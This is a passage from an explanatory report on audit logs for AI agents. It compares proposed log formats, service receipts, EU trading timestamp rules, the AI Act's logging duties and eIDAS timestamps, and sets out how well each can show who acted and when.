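Coverage here is 194 ÷ 200, or 97%. The expected number, 200, must come from a source other than the agent's own log. Otherwise a missing entry would lower both numbers equally, and coverage would always look perfect. Even a true 100% would cover only this database. If the agent had copied the table from a backup disk, the copying might not appear in either log.

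Zhao points out that proving a claim takes more evidence than disproving it. One unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim that a person approved every external email in March. To support the claim, an auditor has to match every email in the gateway's log with an approval. If the approval server has lost an hour of its log, the auditor may not be able to decide either way. Zhao also recommends that the gateway record which program sent each email. Without that record, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the agent sent an email that is missing from its log.

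Logs kept by other companies' agents can also provide evidence. If agent A sends agent B a request to delete a table, agent B's entry in the Flight Recorder format includes the hash of that request. If agent A's operator later deletes the request from its own log, agent B's log will still contain the hash.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, would have the services that agents use produce this evidence routinely. A service that receives a request would:

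1. Find the public key of the agent's owner in the agent's access token.
2. Write a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply.
3. Encrypt the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and sign it with the service's own key.
4. Publish the receipt in a transparency log, where the owner can find it by the token's hash.

The agent can't forge such a receipt because it doesn't have the service's key. Someone who stole the key could backdate a receipt, so Figuera checks whether the key was still valid when the log accepted the receipt.

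An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a dishonest service could help an operator fabricate receipts. Adoption is probably the larger obstacle, because services would have to do extra work mainly for the benefit of other companies' customers. Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to do this.

### Two proposed log formats

Independent records are easier to compare if they use the same fields. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, and Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, each propose a common format, partly with European logging rules in mind. SCITT is an IETF framework in which one party signs a statement and an independent service registers it. In Emirdag's version, the agent's operator signs each record and an outside custodian stores it and returns a signed receipt. Both formats use hash chains, but they treat time and identity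 differently:

| | Agent Audit Trail | SCITT-based format |
|---|---|---|
| Times in a record | When the event occurred | When the action finished, when the operator's software captured it and, optionally, when the custodian accepted it |
| Outside evidence of time | Optional timestamp token | The acceptance time in the custodian's receipt |
| Agent's name | An identifier that should survive restarts | An identifier that survives restarts and model updates |
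| One particular run | A required session identifier | A required session identifier and an optional one for the running program |
| Model version | Optional | Required |
| Signature | Optional, normally with the agent's key | Required, with the operator's key |
| Who writes the record | The agent, or preferably separate software at higher trust levels | The operator's software |

Sharif forbids backdating, but the basic check only tests whether times go backwards within a session, so a log an operator has rebuilt with new dates would pass. The optional timestamp token would expose the change if the operator had obtained one when the original log was written. Sharif recommends these tokens for agents at the two highest trust levels.

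The August version of the draft also requires some entries to be written before an action. For example, a high-risk system that is about to change a database has to record the authorisation first and the result afterwards. This could show that a check came before the action. But a field in the entry records whether the software wrote it beforehand, and without outside evidence a reader has to trust that field.

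Emirdag's custodian is stricter and rejects any record that the operator's software submits more than 300 seconds after capturing the action. This limits how far the operator can backdate the capture, but not the action, which only has to come before the capture. For example, the custodian would accept a record captured at 14:10 and submitted at 14:11 that states the action took place at 09:00. An auditor should therefore treat a long gap between the action and capture times as a warning sign.

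The custodian also checks for missing sequence numbers. This check reveals records that were removed after being numbered, but not actions that the operator never numbered. Emirdag acknowledges that if the operator and the custodian collude, they can invent or suppress records without an outsider noticing.

The SCITT-based format provides better evidence of which organisation is responsible, because the operator has to register its signing key with the custodian in advance. The operator still chooses the agent's name, however. In the Agent Audit Trail, an agent at the lowest trust level has no cryptographic identity, so its name is no more reliable than one in an ordinary log entry.

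Neither format is a standard. Sharif's and Emirdag's are both individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit, and the IETF's database shows no sign of IETF endorsement. Each draft expires within six months unless its author updates it. Emirdag's April version was due to expire on 15 October 2026, and Sharif's August version expires on 19 February 2027.

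## European rules for trading algorithms and for high-risk AI

Sharif's and Emirdag's log formats are voluntary, but EU law requires some organisations to record automated decisions. EU rules for financial markets, which have applied since 2018, limit clock error to as little as 100 microseconds and require a code identifying the person or algorithm responsible for an order. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act don't apply yet, and they neither limit clock error nor require such a code.

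### Clock limits for trading

The market rules come from MiFID II, a 2014 directive, and its companion regulation, MiFIR. A regulator who suspects manipulation may have to put orders that several firms sent to several exchanges into sequence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) notes that an exchange can receive several thousand orders a second, so timestamps in whole seconds are too coarse for some kinds of surveillance. It required exchanges and their members to synchronise their clocks with UTC, within a maximum error that it set for each kind of trading.

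A revised version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), replaced these rules on 2 March 2026. It sets the following limits:

| Who keeps the clock | Maximum error | Timestamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange that processes an order in 1 millisecond or less | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| A slower exchange | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
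| A member that uses high-frequency trading algorithms | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Anyone trading by voice, by negotiation or through quotes that need a human reply | 1 second | 1 second |
| A company that publishes or combines trade data | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

The revision kept the 100-microsecond limit but cut the matching timestamp unit from 1 microsecond to 0.1. It also extended the clock rules to companies that publish trade data and to firms that regularly trade with their own clients outside an exchange. The 2025 table omits the old table's row for members' "any other trading activity", which had a 1-millisecond limit. The Commission changed the table again in a *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) adopted on 13 July, so firms should check the current version before relying on these figures.

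A unit of 0.1 microseconds is a thousand times finer than the permitted error. The extra digits let an exchange distinguish between orders that its own clock stamped within the same microsecond, but they don't help in comparing two firms' clocks.

A limit of 100 microseconds is demanding, because a quartz clock that drifts by 20 ppm reaches it in five seconds. NTP over the public internet usually keeps a clock only to within tens of milliseconds of UTC, so firms need a better time source, such as a satellite receiver. A clock that smears a leap second would exceed the limit within about nine seconds of starting the smear. The GPS fault of January 2016, which caused an error of 13.7 microseconds, would have stayed within the limit.

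Exchanges and their members must also be able to demonstrate "traceability to UTC". They must document how their timestamping system works, identify the exact point at which it applies a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the system at least once a year. The exact point matters because a message can wait inside a computer before the software stamps it, and the timestamp will then be late even if the clock is accurate.

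Exchanges also face a financial penalty. The EU is setting up a combined feed of share prices whose operator will pay exchanges part of its revenue. Under the published text of the European Commission (2025) regulation, the operator can suspend payments to an exchange whose clocks no longer meet the standard.

### Two orders 60 microseconds apart

Suppose two firms that use high-frequency algorithms each send an order to buy the same share. Firm A's log records its order at 100 microseconds after 10:00:00, and firm B's log records its order at 160 microseconds after 10:00:00. Both firms' clocks comply with the rules.

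Firm A may have sent its order at any time from 0 to 200 microseconds after 10:00:00, and firm B from 60 to 260. The timestamps are only 60 microseconds apart, and the ordering rule requires a gap of more than 100 + 100 = 200 microseconds, so it is impossible to tell from them which firm acted first.

If both orders went to the same exchange, its clock shows which arrived first. This usually settles which firm was entitled to trade first, but not which sent its order first, because one order may have had further to travel. The firms' traceability records may settle that. If they show that each clock was within 25 microseconds of UTC at the time, the combined error falls to 50 microseconds, and firm A certainly sent first.

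The distance between two firms' servers can show that neither firm copied the other's order, even if a regulator doesn't know which order came first. The two orders were at most 260 microseconds apart, and light travels only 78 kilometres in that time. If firm A's servers were in Paris and firm B's were in Frankfurt, more than 400 kilometres away, neither order could have been a response to the other.

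US rules are looser for brokers. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for US shares and options, requires exchanges to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of NIST's time, but brokers only within 50 milliseconds, or one second for orders they handle manually. The timestamps on two brokers' electronic orders must therefore differ by more than 100 milliseconds to establish which order came first, 500 times the gap needed in the European example.

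### Who decided and who executed

Under a separate regulation, 2017/580, an exchange must keep a record of every order with two fields about responsibility inside the firm that sent it. One identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, meaning the choice to buy or sell a particular thing. The other identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, such as choosing the exchange or the conditions of the order. Three orders from an invented firm might look like this:

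| What happened | Investment decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| A trader chose the share and placed the order | Trader's identifier | Trader's identifier |
| A trader chose the share and an algorithm placed the order | Trader's identifier | ALGO-17 |
| One algorithm chose the share and another placed the order | ALGO-42 | ALGO-17 |

The record also identifies the firm, by a registered code, and the client. If the client made the decision, the firm leaves the decision field empty.

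Regulation 2017/590, on the reports that firms send to regulators after a trade, requires a firm to give each set of code or trading strategy its own designation. The firm must use that designation consistently and never give it to another algorithm. If several people shared a decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand.

In the Lepton case, Horizon's recovery process would have gone in the execution field. An AI agent's log could also use both fields. If Alice asked agent A to tidy a database and the agent chose to delete table T, the log would list Alice beside the task and agent A beside the decision to delete the table.

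The accuracy of the fields still depends on the firm's honesty. A firm that wanted to protect a trader could blame an algorithm, and neither regulation requires a digital signature linking the order to the code that produced it. A designation also doesn't identify a particular running copy of an algorithm. Because the rules allow only one name per field, the fields don't show how a trader and a program shared a decision. A trader who approves every suggestion from an AI model within a second may be recorded as primarily responsible while having little influence on the decisions.

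MiFIR requires firms and exchanges each to keep their order data for five years, so regulators can check one record against the other. To avoid a mismatch, a firm that changed an order's time or price in its own records would also have to get the exchange to change its copy.

### What high-risk AI systems must log

Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and remote biometric identification. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Trading isn't on the list, so an AI model that trades shares falls under the market rules but generally not under the AI Act's logging rules. Agent A, which tidies a company's database, probably falls under neither set of rules.

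Three articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs that are under its control.
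- **Article 26** requires the deployer, which uses the system, to keep the logs under its own control.

Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific fields to log only for remote biometric identification systems. For other high-risk systems, it states the purposes the logs must serve, and the provider has to work out what to record. A hiring system, for example, might need to log that it ranked 200 applicants, which version ranked them and whether a manager overruled the ranking.

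Six months can also be too short. Suppose the system rejects an applicant on 1 March 2028, and in November the applicant learns of similar complaints and sues. The employer may have lawfully deleted the log in September. Keeping logs for as long as applicants can bring a claim would prevent this. A court might well decide that a "period appropriate to the intended purpose" requires it, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

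### The stricter list for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a police watchlist. It doesn't include unlocking a phone with a face. For these systems, Article 12 specifies a minimum log:

1. The date and time at which each use started and ended.
2. The database that the system searched.
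3. The input data, such as a face image, that led to a match.
4. The identity of the people who verified the result.

Normally at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The fourth item lets an investigator find and question them. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and the log might then identify only one person or nobody.

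The log doesn't have to include faces that produced no match. This protects passers-by, but investigators can't use a log that meets only the minimum requirements to find people the system failed to recognise.

The list requires times but no particular accuracy. Suppose a judge authorises a live search at 10:00:00 and the system's log shows that it started at 10:00:40. We can be certain that the search started after the authorisation only if the two clocks' errors add up to less than 40 seconds. Any well-run computer's clock is easily accurate enough, but if the police can't document their clock's error, a defence lawyer can reasonably question whether the authorisation came first.

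### What the AI Act leaves out

| | EU trading rules | AI Act's logging articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reference time | UTC | None specified |
| Maximum clock error | 100 microseconds to 1 second | None specified |
| Person responsible | Named for decisions and execution inside the firm | Named only when verifying biometric matches |
| Software responsible | A unique designation | None specified |
| Digital signature or hash chain | None specified | None specified |
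| Minimum storage | Five years | Usually six months |

The Act's other articles fill some of these gaps. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This should give their logs some protection, but it does little to stop an operator from rewriting its own log. The provider must also document the system's version, but Article 12 does not require each log entry to include the version or identify the agent instance.

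The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the Act covers everything from exam-marking software to medical devices and lawmakers usually leave such details to technical standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can comply in another way.

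ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is meant to supply many of the details. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), covers the capabilities and requirements of a logging system, along with an information model, which is a common description of events and their properties. A provider would use the standard together with a risk management system to decide which events matter. If two companies follow the same information model, an investigator can match their logs without first working out what each field means.

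The international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. Both are meant to support Article 12.

### The new timetable

The logging duties should have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. It blames late standards and delays in setting up national authorities for making compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. The new dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, are:

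| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause, because other parts of the Act are unaffected. But many systems will be exempt from the logging duties even after these dates, because under Article 111 the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's original wording gave systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply in any case, which matters for police use of facial recognition.

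The amendment removes machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those of Articles 12 and 19, to the machinery rules. These additions should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment.

### Qualified timestamps and seals

An operator that wants its logs to carry weight in court can already use eIDAS, the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services. It gives special legal effect to "qualified" services. A national authority supervises the providers of these services, and an independent body audits them at least every two years.

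A qualified timestamp is a timestamp token from such a provider. Under Article 41, courts must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data hasn't changed since. The provider must use an accurate time source linked to UTC. The usual European standard for these services requires accuracy of one second or better. That is enough for most AI logs, but it is 10,000 times coarser than the limit for high-frequency trading.

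A qualified seal is an organisation's version of a signature. It needs a certificate from a qualified provider and a secure device that holds the private key. Under Article 35, courts must presume that the sealed data is intact and came from the organisation named in the certificate.

Suppose the company that runs agent A seals the log entry about table T and gets a qualified timestamp for it at 14:03:20. In a dispute, the company doesn't have to prove that the entry existed by then, give or take a second, or that it came from the company. The other side has to produce evidence against this. But the law doesn't presume that agent A deleted the table, or that the deletion happened at 14:03:07, because the company could have sealed a false entry.

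A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers. Courts must presume that the records in such a ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order. This is close to what a tamper-evident log needs, but the presumption covers the order in which records entered the ledger, not the order of the events they describe.

These presumptions are much narrower than the English presumption that computers work correctly. Under eIDAS, an outsider has to audit the service first, and the presumption doesn't cover whether the contents of the sealed document are true. If Fujitsu had sealed the Lepton spreadsheet, a court would have known that it came from Fujitsu, but would have had no more reason to believe that the subpostmaster reversed the payment.

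### Whether AI operators should keep similar records

The main argument for trading-grade records is that AI agents, like traders, act across many organisations at once. Regulators wanted a common time so that events could be reconstructed across several exchanges, and the same reason applies to an agent that moves between several companies' servers. It would have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, where investigators had to estimate the times of most actions. Trading also provides evidence that a legal duty can work. Thousands of firms now keep such records, and few would have agreed on a common limit on clock error and a common way of naming algorithms if the law had not required it.

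Cost is the obvious objection, especially for clocks. The Commission matched the required accuracy to the type and speed of trading "to avoid unnecessary operational costs", and it allows clocks to be off by up to a second where people have to reply to quotes, because few events then fall within the same second. An AI model often needs several seconds to choose its next step, so by the same reasoning most agents could have a one-second limit, which ordinary NTP can meet. Code that an agent starts may send thousands of commands a second to one database, but the database's own clock can put those in order.

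At the Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, an operator with 100,000 events a day would accumulate about 93 gigabytes in five years, which fits on an ordinary laptop. That figure covers only times, names and hashes. The prompts, documents and replies take far more space and are also the most sensitive part of the record.

Reporting data to regulators is a heavier burden than storing it. Banks and exchanges already send overlapping data under several laws. FESE, the trade association for European exchanges, welcomed an effort to rationalise these requirements in its *Response to ESMA consultation on the review of RTS 22 and 24* (2025). A small company with one hiring tool would find this kind of reporting much harder to manage than a bank does. The AI Act avoids most of this burden because operators keep their own logs and an authority asks for them when it has a reason.

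Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. An order record contains a price, a quantity and a few codes, but an agent's log may contain a person's medical questions or a draft letter to a lawyer. Keeping such a log for five years would be hard to reconcile with EU data protection law, which requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. Privacy concerns have led even a market regulator to collect less. In February 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the Consolidated Audit Trail.

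An operator could keep times, identifiers and hashes for five years and delete the content after six months. An investigator could then establish which agent contacted a database and when, and could use the hashes to check any copy of the content that someone else had kept. Without such a copy, the investigator could not find out from the hashes what the agent had been told to do. For a hiring system or a police search, the affected person may need that content, so the law would have to let them have it preserved before the six months ran out.

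There is a stronger case for copying the decision and execution fields than for copying the clock limits. The fields need only a few bytes and no special hardware, and a random code can stand in for a person's name. Exchanges commonly do this already. A member sends a short number with each order and separately gives the exchange the list that links numbers to people. But European trading firms and their algorithms belong to a supervised industry in which every firm has a registered code. AI operators have no equivalent register, so a law that required a named agent for each action would also have to specify who assigns the names.
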